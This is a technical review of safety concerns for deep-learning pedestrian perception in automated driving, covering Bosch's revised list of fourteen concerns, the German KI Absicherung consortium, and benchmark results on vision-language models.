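| Kept | Inadequate separation of test and training data | Leakage in the development cycle | Data and dataset preparation |
| Kept | Dependence on labelling quality | Insufficient labelling quality | Data and dataset preparation |
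| Extended | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Open-world context |
| Extended | (same) | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Open-world context |
| Extended | (same) | Susceptibility to data biases | Data and dataset preparation |
| Extended | (same) | Domain mismatch | Data and dataset preparation |
| Extended | Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges | DNN characteristics |
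| Extended | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | Analysis and evaluation |
| New | None | Idiosyncrasies of training | DNN characteristics |
| New | None | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Analysis and evaluation |

Most of the list's growth comes from the 2020 concern about the data distribution, which became four concerns. The other two extended entries only became broader.

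The four parts are already recognisable in the 2020 text. Willers and colleagues wrote that a description in terms such as weather and daylight may leave out something that affects the network, that a dataset may over-represent or under-represent some factors, and that the position and angle of a sensor may vary between versions of a car. Describing the ODD, collecting enough data from it and checking that the cameras match are separate tasks, so with a single entry for all of them, a team could mark the concern as handled after doing only part of the work.

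Five of the six concerns that the authors count as unchanged also received new names, some of which slightly change the meaning. "Dependence on labelling quality", which is unavoidable for any supervised network, became "insufficient labelling quality", a defect that a project can try to show is absent. The entry on rare situations lost the word "critical", and the authors now point out that not every rare case is difficult for the network.

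### Why two concerns were new

"Idiosyncrasies of training" covers the side effects of decisions developers make during training, such as which data to emphasise or which loss function to use. According to Abrecht and colleagues, the 2020 paper treated the process that produces the network's parameters as a black box. They added this concern because knowing about such decisions can show where more analysis is needed. For example, if a team expands its training data with artificially altered images, someone should check that those images are realistic. Abrecht and colleagues expect developers to justify their choices with evidence about possible harmful effects.

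This fills a gap in the 2020 list, whose entry on metrics covered how developers measure a finished network but not what they optimise when training it. Under that list, a team could have had excellent data and labels and still have trained its network with a loss function that treats all mistakes alike.

"Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation" concerns the differences between what developers want, what they write down and what the trained network does. The authors argue that deep learning makes it unusually hard to work out intentions and write requirements, though they acknowledge one could argue that these tasks belong to systems and safety engineering and not on a list about DNNs. The difficulty arises because developers do not implement the specification directly. The network's behaviour emerges from the data and the training, and two networks with the same score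 can have quite different weaknesses.

They also give an organisational reason for including the entry, which is to highlight the need for systems, safety and machine learning engineers to work together. That is a sensible use for a checklist, but it is a different criterion from whether the entry is the source of an insufficiency. The entry also overlaps with limited specifiability of the ODD, since a network's intended behaviour cannot be fully specified without a full description of the world it operates in, which nobody can give.

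### Four categories and five kinds of engineer

The 2020 concerns were in a plain numbered list. Abrecht and colleagues group the revised concerns by their main origin: the open world, the data, the network or its evaluation. They regard only the data and network categories as specific to deep learning. Any perception component, whether or not it uses deep learning, has to cope with an open world and needs evaluation.

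The categories are meant to help an organisation divide the work among five technical roles: system engineers, machine learning engineers, data engineers, safety engineers, and verification and validation engineers. If a team records who deals with each concern, it can see where one engineer depends on another. For instance, data engineers would presumably take the lead on label quality, but the people who test the network need to know how reliable the labels are.

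The five roles do not correspond one to one with the four categories, and some concerns need several roles. Misalignment is in the evaluation category, yet the authors want three kinds of engineer to discuss it. Poor labels are in the data category, but they cause the network to learn errors when they are in the training set and distort its score when they are in the test set. Domain mismatch also has both effects. A team that assigned each category to one department would risk addressing only part of such a concern.

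The categories can separate a cause from its detection, as they do for rare cases. The open-world category contains insufficient coverage, which includes unusual objects that appear too seldom in the data for the network to learn them well. The evaluation category contains unknown predictions for rare cases, because testers also have too few examples to find out how the network handles them. One missing set of images can therefore raise both concerns. The categories recover part of the distinction that the new definition dropped, although the authors do not present them this way.

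### What the papers leave out

In the abstract, Abrecht and colleagues credit feedback from "various domain and safety experts in the field". In the body of the article, they refer to discussions among safety experts in automated driving and safe AI, and attribute the changes to feedback from the engineers involved. Neither the 2023 version nor the journal version gives the number of experts, their employers or the questions they answered. Neither describes a workshop or a vote, or lists rejected candidate concerns.

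The 2020 paper is hardly more informative. Willers and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at nine concerns. They thank two reviewers, Peter Schlicht and Christian Hellert, and the consortium of the German research project "Safe AI" (KI Absicherung), which partly funded the work, but they do not say whether the reviewers changed any of the concerns.

Schlicht co-wrote the paper that lists five insufficiencies, one of which, lack of efficiency, Bosch did not adopt as an entry. Raafatnia, who worked on both Bosch lists, also co-wrote a 2020 paper with Schwalbe and others that lists four: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. People who knew each other's work divided the same subject into four, five and nine parts in the same year, so they probably had grounds for disagreement. The 2024 article compares the lists, but there is no published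 record of how these people discussed the differences.

The number of entries does not show which list is the most complete. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger claim comprehensive coverage with five categories, and Abrecht and colleagues call their fourteen concerns comprehensive. In *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, Germi and Rahtu (2022) dismiss earlier lists as either vague or shallow, though their abstract does not name Bosch's, and set out to provide a complete one. A category as wide as "lack of generalisation" can include several of Bosch's data concerns, so a short list may cover as much as a long one while giving engineers less to act on. Readers can look for gaps in CV-HAZOP's grid, but they cannot check Bosch's four categories in the same way because nothing determines how many concerns each category should contain.

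*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) had already used a more transparent procedure. Adler and colleagues set research questions, searched a literature database, and fixed criteria for including or excluding papers. They documented each step, so others can repeat the search, and discussed what might make the result invalid. Willers and colleagues comment that the validity of the resulting list of challenges remains to be shown. The same is true of their own nine concerns and of the later fourteen.

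## The fourteen concerns and how each leads to perception errors

Developers meet the fourteen concerns roughly in the order of Bosch's four categories, and a problem they overlook at one stage becomes harder to notice at the next. If nobody thinks of wheelchair users when describing the ODD, the dataset will probably contain few of them, the network will learn little about them, and a test set from the same recordings will not reveal the problem.

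### The open world

"Highly limited specifiability of the ODD" means nobody can list everything in the world that affects the network's perception. If a team describes its ODD by ten factors, such as weather, time of day and road type, with five values each, it gets 9,765,625 combinations, but none specifies the colour of a pedestrian's coat or the shadow of a bridge. If the network misses pedestrians who have low sun behind them, and the description omits low sun, nobody will request such images or test for the failure. Abrecht and colleagues therefore suggest using the description to plan where and when to record, and recording on real roads to capture details that nobody specified. Test tracks and synthetic images are less suitable because they contain mostly what someone chose to include.

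Another concern is insufficient coverage, where a team knows exactly what data it needs but doesn't have enough of it. Suppose four images in a dataset of a million show a horse-drawn carriage, and the network gives the right class a probability of only 0.1 in each. The loss on each image is about 2.3, but together the four add less than 0.00001 to the average loss that training minimises. Correcting them would barely lower that average, so training may well leave them wrong. Each such case is rare, but there can be very many of them. If 10,000 different oddities each turn up once per million kilometres, a car meets one every 100 kilometres on average. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the probability of unusual events on the road may fall off too slowly for developers to neglect them.

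Distributional shift over time makes a once adequate dataset outdated. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, and a detector trained on them will generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. The bounding box is in the right place, but a pedestrian walking at about 5 kilometres per hour covers less than 3 metres in two seconds, while a scooter at 20 kilometres per hour covers 11. A component that predicts where people are heading could therefore predict that the rider will reach the car's lane much later than they actually will. Other shifts are seasonal, or happen gradually as fashions change and sensors age. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring the system in the field, partly because test results apply only to the conditions in which the testers collected their images.

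### The data

Insufficient labelling quality does the most damage when the errors are consistent. For example, if annotators regularly leave out people sitting on kerbs, the network learns to leave them out too, and testing it against labels with the same omissions does not detect the error. When boxes are drawn sometimes slightly too large and sometimes slightly too small, much of the error averages out, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a little noise in the training labels may even help a network generalise.

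Good labels are hard to get even for simple questions. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% to 80% agreement between people judging short descriptions of road images, depending on the set of descriptions. They disagreed partly over words, since a pick-up truck can count as a vehicle, a car or a truck. For *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) relabelled 1,000 images from the public dataset nuScenes because other researchers had reported errors in its annotations. Two people each labelled half the images and then checked each other's work, with perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence of correct labels than agreement between people who label the same images independently, because someone checking existing labels may accept an omission they would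 not have made themselves.

Susceptibility to data biases differs from poor coverage, which is a gap between the data and the world, because a bias can come from data that match the world perfectly. Wheelchair users are rarer on the street than walking pedestrians, so a representative dataset contains fewer of them, and the network may detect them less reliably for that reason alone. Developers can add more images of them, but this may introduce another bias. If most of the new images come from outside one hospital, for example, the network may come to depend on the building in the background. Abrecht and colleagues point out that nobody specifies such properties. These properties emerge in training, and testers may not know what to look for. Evaluating each group of people separately helps, but only for groups that someone has thought to include.

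Domain mismatch arises when the development data come from a different place, camera or process than the images the car will receive. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, measured its effect on route planners built from vision-language models (VLMs), networks that take both images and text as input. They trained a planner on drives in Boston and compared its planned positions over the next three seconds with those of the real car. The average error was 0.15 metres in Boston and 1.13 metres in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so a 1.13-metre error could take it out of its lane. Because the planner outputs a path rather than a set of detected objects, these figures do not show how much of the error began in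 perception.

The remaining data concern is leakage between training and test sets. If a video camera records ten frames per second and developers assign frames to the two sets at random, many test images will be nearly identical to a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier. Developers usually guard against this by keeping each recording within a single set. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) does this, dividing 802 scenes into 739 for training, 25 for validation and 38 for testing. Its scenes come from nuScenes, which covers only Boston and Singapore, so two scenes in different sets could still show the same street. The Cityscapes dataset avoids this by assigning each city to a single set.

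Information can also leak without duplicate images. Developers who repeatedly test new versions on the same test set and keep the best-scoring one gradually fit their network to that set. A milder form of leakage occurs in the main experiments of Cui and colleagues, who adapt a planner to Singapore using unlabelled images from the same Singapore set they test it on. They disclose this and also ran a control with separate images.

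### The network

Among the side effects that Bosch calls "idiosyncrasies of training" are those of the loss function. The ordinary average loss treats a person classified as road and a bus classified as a truck as equally bad if the network gave the right class the same probability in both cases. Developers can correct this by giving each example a weight wᵢ for its severity:

R̂_w(C) = (1/N) Σ wᵢ L(C(xᵢ), yᵢ)

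When all weights are 1, this is the ordinary empirical risk. If the person has a weight of 10, the bus has a weight of 1, and the loss on each is 2.3, the person adds 23 to the sum and the bus adds 2.3. Showing the network the image of the person ten times would have the same effect on the sum.

Weighting some errors more heavily also has side effects. A high penalty for missing people makes the network more likely to report a pedestrian in doubtful cases, and a car that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. Similarly, training a network on manipulated images to resist adversarial patches can make it perform worse on ordinary images.

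Cui and colleagues found that their planners had learned to do without the camera. The planners originally received the camera image and a text prompt with the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. When the researchers replaced every camera frame with plain grey, the planning error fell by 0.6%, because the numbers in the prompt were enough to predict the path in the training data. An ordinary test of planning error would not have revealed this. The researchers fixed the problem by removing the numbers and supplying three consecutive frames, from which a network can work out speed and acceleration.

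Next on the list are "uncertainty quantification challenges". Many networks calculate confidence with the softmax function, which turns a score zₖ for each class into a number between 0 and 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a detector's only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and it gives a scooter rider the scores 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these into 94%, 5% and 2% (rounded). The percentages must add up to 100 across these three classes, so an object that belongs to none of them can still receive high confidence for one of them.

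Engineers distinguish uncertainty that comes from the data, as when rain half hides a person, from uncertainty that comes from the model, as when its training data may have included nothing similar. A network can learn to estimate data uncertainty directly. Estimating model uncertainty takes extra steps, such as running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the results. Both estimates come from a trained network, so they can be wrong just like its other outputs.

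Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested a related check in 2026. The VLM LLaVA listed the objects in each of 1,000 images five times, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the first list agreed with the other four. The check flagged 305 of 310 wrong answers, but also 633 of 690 right ones. A car that slowed down at every flag would have slowed down for 938 of the 1,000 images. (The 690 presumably rest on a lenient standard, since in the study's main test LLaVA's lists matched the labels exactly for only 78 images.)

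A network is brittle if its output changes although the meaning of the input has not. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, measured this with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. The hazard score of a road image was its best match with sentences such as "a cyclist in the lane" minus its best match with sentences such as "a clear lane ahead". A positive score counted as a hazard. Richards then degraded 2,000 images in seven ways, at five strengths each, and recorded how often the verdict changed:

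| Change to the image | Verdicts changed | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Motion blur mostly changed verdicts from hazard to no hazard, while occlusion (covering part of the image) mostly did the reverse. Not all of these changes show brittleness in Bosch's sense, because occlusion hid up to 60% of the image, and a mostly hidden road is no longer obviously clear. There were also no correct answers for checking the verdicts on the undamaged images, so some changes may have been corrections. Still, motion blur switched a fifth of all verdicts from hazard to no hazard, which is hard to justify.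 A monitor that tracks how far CLIP's internal representation of an image moves would not necessarily detect such changes, because Richards found that this distance was only a rough guide to the change in hazard score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.71 for JPEG compression but 0.46 for motion blur and 0.27 for occlusion.

Incomprehensibility makes all of these problems harder to trace. A network learns its features during training, and most of them do not correspond to anything an engineer would name. If the network misses a pedestrian in front of a shop window, nobody can look up whether the reflections, the clothing or the person's posture caused the error.

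Cui and colleagues used a more direct method than statistical tests. They paired 100 Singapore scenes with similar Boston scenes, ran a planner on each Singapore scene, and replaced either the image or the text values at one layer with those from the matching Boston scene. The further this moved the planned path, the more that layer contributed to the difference between the cities. The image values mattered most in the earliest layers of all three models, but the text values mattered more in the middle layers of two models. The guaranteed margin of error for each measurement, 0.6 metres, is larger than the thresholds of 0.30 to 0.42 metres used to sort the layers by their image values, though the true error is probably smaller. Even so, adapting the layers according to this analysis left a smaller gap between the cities than any other adaptation method they tried. The analysis did not identify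 what the network had failed to learn about Singapore.

### The evaluation

In the case of "misalignment of intention, specification and implementation", developers may want a detector that protects everyone on the road, but they can specify only a dataset, a loss function and an architecture. Many different networks satisfy that specification equally well.

Two networks can have the same overall score but quite different weaknesses, which a developer who compared only overall scores would miss. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six openly available VLMs on yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both answered 66.7% of the questions correctly. PaliGemma was about equally accurate when the right answer was yes (67.8%) and when it was no (65.8%), but SmolVLM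 got 85.8% right when the answer was no and only 43.8% when it was yes.

The concern about "safety-agnostic performance evaluation" is that average metrics ignore how much each error matters. In an invented test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 are within braking distance of the car. Recall is the share of them that a detector finds:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, far away (of 900) | 48 | 20 |
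| Missed, within braking distance (of 100) | 2 | 30 |
| Recall, all pedestrians | 95% | 95% |
| Recall, far away | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| Recall, within braking distance | 98% | 70% |
| Misses, with near ones counted ten times | 68 | 320 |

Both detectors miss 50 people, so overall recall cannot distinguish them, but recall within braking distance and severity weighting can. If missing a nearby person counts w times as much as missing a distant one, the weighted total of misses is 48 + 2w for A and 20 + 30w for B. The totals are equal at w = 1, and A's is lower for any larger w, so the team does not have to agree on an exact weight above 1.

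The ranking of detectors can depend on the weight. A third detector that misses 10 far pedestrians and 5 near ones beats A at a weight of 10 (60 against 68) but loses at a weight of 20 (110 against 88). Someone then has to decide how much worse it is to miss a near pedestrian than a far one, and more test data cannot settle that. The composition of the test set also matters, since a set full of large, unobstructed pedestrians will make any detector look good.

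The last concern, unknown predictions for rare cases, remains even with a good metric because there may be too few examples to test. If a test set contains 20 wheelchair users and the detector finds all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 examples without a miss. There may be no examples of wheelchair users at night in heavy rain, but under ISO 21448, the manufacturer is still expected to account for the risk from such cases. Some rare cases are also impossible for any camera network to handle. When a parked van hides most of a pedestrian, better training may not help, and the car may need another sensor.

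### When concerns combine

Suppose a detector finds 98% of pedestrians on streets from its training data but only 80% on other streets, because the team recorded too few streets. If the developers split their frames at random, nearly every test image shows a street that is also in the training data, and the detector scores about 98%. Setting aside whole streets for testing would give 80%, a more realistic score because most streets the car drives on once it is on sale will be new. The leak between training and test data hides the poor coverage, so the developers don't see that they need to record more streets.

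Measures against one concern can worsen another. When training images are weighted by severity, a wrong label on an image with a weight of 10 counts ten times as much as one on an image with a weight of 1. Showing the network wheelchair users more often than they occur on the street may improve their detection, but it also distorts the confidence values, which then reflect how often wheelchair users appear in training.

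Domain mismatch can go undetected because a network's confidence values become less accurate on images unlike its training data. In unfamiliar surroundings, the network should report low confidence so that the car slows down or asks the driver to take over. But a network trained in Boston is less likely to give a reliable warning in Singapore, where the warning is more necessary.

### Vision-language models and the limits of the list

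Carmakers and researchers are exploring vision-language models (VLMs) for driving, to describe scenes, answer questions about them or plan a path. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a 2025 survey by Sathyam and Li of the robotaxi company Zoox, contrasts VLMs with conventional perception networks. A conventional network learns one task with a fixed set of classes from labelled examples, whereas a VLM first learns from vast numbers of images paired with text. This training should help a VLM cope with unfamiliar objects, but the survey lists invented content and failures on unfamiliar data as open problems.

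Vision-language models (VLMs) fall outside the scope of Bosch's list because they typically produce a sentence or a single path rather than dense outputs. The list is also written for sensor input, while a VLM receives text as well. A team that wants to put a VLM in a car may still use the list because nothing closer is available.

In the 2026 study by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, three models listed the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from Boston. GPT-4o missed 2,123 objects and invented 154, GPT-4.5-preview missed 1,591 and invented 252, and LLaVA missed 2,862 and invented 1,418. Newer models may well do better. People in the field call both kinds of error "hallucination". In Bosch's terms, a missed or invented object is an output insufficiency rather than a fifteenth concern, and the concern is whatever causes it, such as poor coverage or a bias in the data.

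The 2025 study found that GPT-4o mentioned 78% of the annotated road users in 500 images, LLaVA 56% and MiniCPM-V only 26%. The last figure is doubtful because Mahawatta Dona and colleagues discarded sentences of more than 50 characters, and MiniCPM-V tended to write long ones. They themselves remark that the model did not seem to miss anything. The length limit may have made it look much worse than it is, and the list does cover this kind of evaluation problem.

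The grey-image experiment is harder to match to one of the fourteen concerns. It suggests that a VLM may answer from its text input, or from associations it learned in training, rather than from the road in front of the car. Gangisetty and colleagues designed their benchmark to test for this, with 520 images and 26,788 question-and-answer pairs. The six models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The best reached 78% accuracy on the weather questions. The smallest, Moondream, got 80% right at night but 37% in clear daytime scenes, probably because it tends to answer yes, which is usually correct at night for questions about headlights or lower speed.

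The researchers also added fog, rain or snow to clear images and asked the same questions again. On average across the six models, the answer changed for 29% of the image pairs, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Some answers should stay the same, since fog does not alter whether there is a traffic light, but Moondream's answers hardly depended on the weather even though the questions were largely about it. The models had even more trouble with negation. When the question asked whether a driver should *not* do something, five of the six models were right 37% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only Qwen2.5-VL did clearly better, at 73%, but it fell to 57% on a second set of questions about junctions.

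When given a blank image instead of a photograph, some models still gave confident driving advice and others refused inconsistently. Gangisetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the models answer from language rather than vision. However, their main test told the models to answer yes or no, without the option of "I cannot tell".

Nguyen and colleagues did leave room for it. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, contains 20,151 questions, each in two versions. One version includes the camera views and moments needed for the answer. The other withholds some of them, so that the right response is to abstain. To tell whether a vehicle is moving, for instance, a model needs more than one moment in time. The images themselves are undamaged, and the vehicle in question often remains visible. The main test put 2,830 of these questions to five openly available models without special training:

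| Model | Correct with sufficient evidence | Answered despite insufficient evidence | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 30.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 55.9% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 59.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 70.6% | 8.6% |

Qwen3-VL answered 83% of motion questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it also abstained when the evidence was missing on only 1% of them. Looking in the wrong place does not explain this, because it correctly located everything relevant in the images for 52% of the motion questions. It could find the vehicle and still answer a question when the view of the vehicle was not enough to settle it.

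When the researchers removed the images entirely, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions, so at least one current model can detect a missing image. Partial evidence is the greater difficulty. It is also far more common on the road, because a parked van hides part of a scene more often than a camera goes blank.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Gemma and Qwen3-VL on matched pairs of questions, which sharply cut the share of unsupported answers, to below 2% for both. Accuracy on questions with sufficient evidence rose above 80%, so the models had not simply learned to abstain more often. They may partly have learned to recognise how this benchmark withholds evidence, which tests on other datasets could check.

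Other driving models clearly depend on their sensors. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports a driving score of 59.2 with all inputs, 31.9 without language, and 2.6 with language alone. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, found that language matters on only a small fraction of routes, but can greatly improve or degrade the driving there. An average over all routes would hide this effect.

Several of these failures fit existing entries. The drop in performance from Boston to Singapore is an example of domain mismatch, and the failures on blurred hazards are examples of brittleness. A tendency to favour yes or no is a bias that doesn't show up in average accuracy. Unsupported answers fit under uncertainty if engineers take that entry to include doubt about whether the images contain the answer.

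Reliance on text in place of the camera seems to deserve its own entry. Idiosyncrasies of training and misalignment could both include it, but they are so broad that they could include almost any failure, and a team that read them would probably not think of replacing the camera images with grey ones. Bosch keeps concerns separate when merging them would hide a practical difference, and this concern has a distinctive test and remedy. Text also introduces its own triggering conditions. In *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), performance on one perception task collapsed when the prompt gave the wrong speed for the car, while shuffling the video frames made little difference. The wrong speed might come from a broken sensor, which ISO 26262 covers, but the network's dependence on the stated speed is an insufficiency under ISO 21448.

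In the weather and negation results, the output often stayed the same when the meaning of the input changed. This is another gap, because brittleness covers only the opposite case, a large change in the output when the meaning stays the same. Robustness training could make the problem worse, since it rewards a network for giving the same answer to altered inputs. Conventional detectors may have this weakness too. For instance, a network trained to ignore fog might also ignore the faint outline of a person in it. An entry for this weakness would therefore be useful beyond VLMs.

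Some designs avoid part of the problem. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes models that use language only during training and drive from their sensors alone. These models have no prompt that could contain a wrong speed or a misleading "not". However, their parameters still contain any associations learned from the text, so developers would still need to test whether the models respond to what is on the road.

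## KI Absicherung: one list for a consortium of carmakers, suppliers and researchers

Bosch's nine concerns soon became part of KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a larger German project in which carmakers, suppliers and researchers worked out how to argue that a DNN detects pedestrians safely. It began on 1 July 2019, ran for 36 months and had a budget of 41 million euros, of which the federal government paid 19.2 million. Volkswagen led it, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy leader and scientific coordinator.

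Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* lists 24 partners: four carmakers, five suppliers (including Bosch, Continental and Valeo), seven technology companies and eight research institutions. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a set of Volkswagen slides (Hüger, 2021), gives the same number. Fraunhofer IAIS also lists three external technology partners and a project management company. *KI Absicherung*, a web page by a researcher from the project, counts four external partners, presumably including that company, and mentions subcontractors. The research institute fortiss describes its own work in the project but is not among the full or external partners Fraunhofer lists, so it may have been a subcontractor. In total, at least 29 organisations contributed, 24 of them as full partners.

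The consortium divided the work into five subprojects: building the detectors, generating synthetic images, developing safety measures, constructing the overall safety argument, and managing the project and its contacts with standards bodies. In Valeo's final report, *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, Nagel (2022) compares the safety measures to medical examinations. Some measures observe the network's behaviour from outside, some look at its internal state, some intervene in the network, and some combine these approaches.

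The partners built several kinds of pedestrian detector. Opel's drew two-dimensional boxes around people, Intel's labelled every pixel, and Heidelberg University's estimated body poses. Valeo worked on three-dimensional boxes, both from a single camera and from camera and lidar combined. Synthetic images let the team specify the scenes it needed but risked a domain mismatch with real images.

### Three lists become one

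Hüger's definition of a safety concern is close to the broad opening sentence of Bosch's 2020 definition, but leaves out the part about roots and black-box traits. The project grouped its concerns by whether they relate to the network, the data or the metrics.

Hüger names three 2020 papers as the basis. One, by Willers and colleagues, contains Bosch's nine concerns. Another is *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, by Timo Sämann of Valeo with Peter Schlicht and Hüger. The third is *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, by Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues.

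Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger group the five insufficiencies by where they appear. Lack of generalisation and lack of robustness appear at the input. For example, a network trained in European cities does worse in Asia, and an insect on the lens can disturb an otherwise familiar image. Lack of explainability concerns the inside of the network. Lack of plausibility concerns the output, as when the network detects a pedestrian of physically impossible size or gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Lack of efficiency concerns the time, memory and number of operations the network needs.

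They also distinguish two kinds of reasons for these weaknesses. They accept "inherited" reasons, which come from the principles of current AI, as given. "Acquired" reasons come from what developers do when they specify the ODD and the data, choose an architecture, train the network and process it afterwards. Many of Bosch's concerns, such as unrepresentative data, are closer to these acquired reasons than to any of the five insufficiencies, so the two lists describe different stages of the same causal chain.

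Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues list "incorrect internal logic" as one of four insufficiencies. The lead author, Gesina Schwalbe of Continental, gives an example in later slides. Wherever a network recognises a head, it should also recognise a person, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with what it has learned.

Those slides, Schwalbe (2023), *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, introduce KI Absicherung as background and then list twelve concerns. These are probably the consortium's merged list, though Schwalbe gives no source for them. The table compares them with the lists in the three papers. The matches with the two shorter lists are approximate.

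| Schwalbe's slides, 2023 | Willers and colleagues: nine | Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger: five | Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues: four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Data distribution is not a good approximation of the real world | Lack of generalisation | None |
| Distributional shift over time | Same | Lack of generalisation | None |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Same | None | None |
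| Labelling quality | Dependence on labelling quality | None | None |
| Separation of training and test data | Inadequate separation of test and training data | None | None |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Same | Lack of explainability | Black-box nature |
| Brittleness | Same | Lack of robustness | Instability |
| Unreliable confidence information | Same | Lack of plausibility (in part) | None |
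| Safety-relevant metric | Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | None | None |
| Insufficient plausibility | None | Lack of plausibility | Incorrect internal logic (in part) |
| Lack of algorithmic efficiency | None | Lack of efficiency | None |
| Inadequate ODD specification | None (part of the data distribution entry) | None (an acquired reason) | None |

The remaining insufficiency of the four, "simple performance issues", has no row of its own because almost any of the data concerns could cause such issues.

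The last three rows are additions to Bosch's nine concerns. Bosch's own revision also made ODD specification a separate concern, but it has no entry for plausibility or efficiency. Leaving out plausibility is consistent with a list of causes of wrong outputs, since a pedestrian floating three metres above the road is itself a wrong output. The plausibility entry is still useful because a simple program can check outputs for impossible sizes and positions while the car is driving.

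Neither Hüger nor Schwalbe explains how the partners merged the lists or whether they rejected any candidates. The authors had plenty of opportunity to discuss their lists, since Sämann co-wrote both of the shorter ones and the acknowledgements in each of those two papers include at least one author of Bosch's.

### Whether slowness deserves its own entry

The lists still differ on efficiency. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger treat it as a separate insufficiency, while Abrecht and colleagues treat latency (the delay before a prediction arrives) as another property to evaluate.

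Bosch's position has some logic, since the same network may be fast on one chip and slow on another. If developers chose an architecture that is too large, that choice is the source of the delay, and Bosch's list already includes architecture choices under the side effects of training. But the list also has an entry for brittleness, which is likewise more of a weakness than a source.

The choice affects when a team notices a problem and how much of the system it examines. Hüger's slides give the processing chain a rate of 20 hertz, or 50 milliseconds per cycle. Suppose a pedestrian detector takes 30 milliseconds, so it passes a latency test. The team then finds that the detector's confidence values are unreliable and decides to run the network ten times per image with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Ten runs in a row take 300 milliseconds, during which a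 car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 4 metres. Running them in parallel would save time but require far more computing capacity, which the car may not have.

The detector was fast enough by itself, but not with the measure that was supposed to make it safer. Adding a backup network would cause the same problem. This is why Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger include memory and the number of operations, and why they distinguish between a network's efficiency alone and with its safety mechanisms. A team using Bosch's list could also measure the whole chain, but the advice to evaluate latency might not lead it to do so before choosing an architecture, so a separate entry seems worthwhile.

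### Method developers and their buddies

A merged list gave the partners a shared vocabulary, but an assurance case also needs evidence. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the project's method as risk-based and its assurance case as evidence-based. According to Hüger's slides, this evidence is difficult to produce because the necessary knowledge is split between "AI Land" and "Safety Land". Machine learning researchers know how to make a network more robust, but may not know what a safety engineer would accept as proof.

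In the project's evidence workstream, the researcher who had developed a mechanism, called the method developer, worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". For each mechanism, the group produced a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN", which was a small piece of the assurance case. GSN stands for goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that connects a safety claim to the arguments and evidence supporting it.

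By 2022 the procedure had four formal roles: method developer, data engineer, test engineer and safety engineer. Method developers and safety engineers kept a catalogue of possible measures and ranked those available for each insufficiency. The test engineer then specified how to test whether a measure worked, and the data engineer checked that there were enough suitable images for a statistically meaningful result. If the measure worked, the safety engineer could use the result in the assurance case. If not, the team either combined it with another measure or took the next one from the catalogue.

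Under this procedure, the method developer ran the tests despite having an interest in a good result. The test engineer's specification and the safety engineer's review limit the risk, but neither is the same as having someone else repeat the test. The slides don't explain what happened when a safety buddy found a developer's evidence unconvincing.

### Brittleness, from requirement to evidence

Hüger works through brittleness as an example. The network must keep performing under "reasonable perturbations". Engineers determine which perturbations are reasonable from the ODD, an analysis of the data and the sensor's specifications. If the ODD includes rain, for instance, the detector has to work in rain, and the camera's data sheet shows how much noise to expect in its images.

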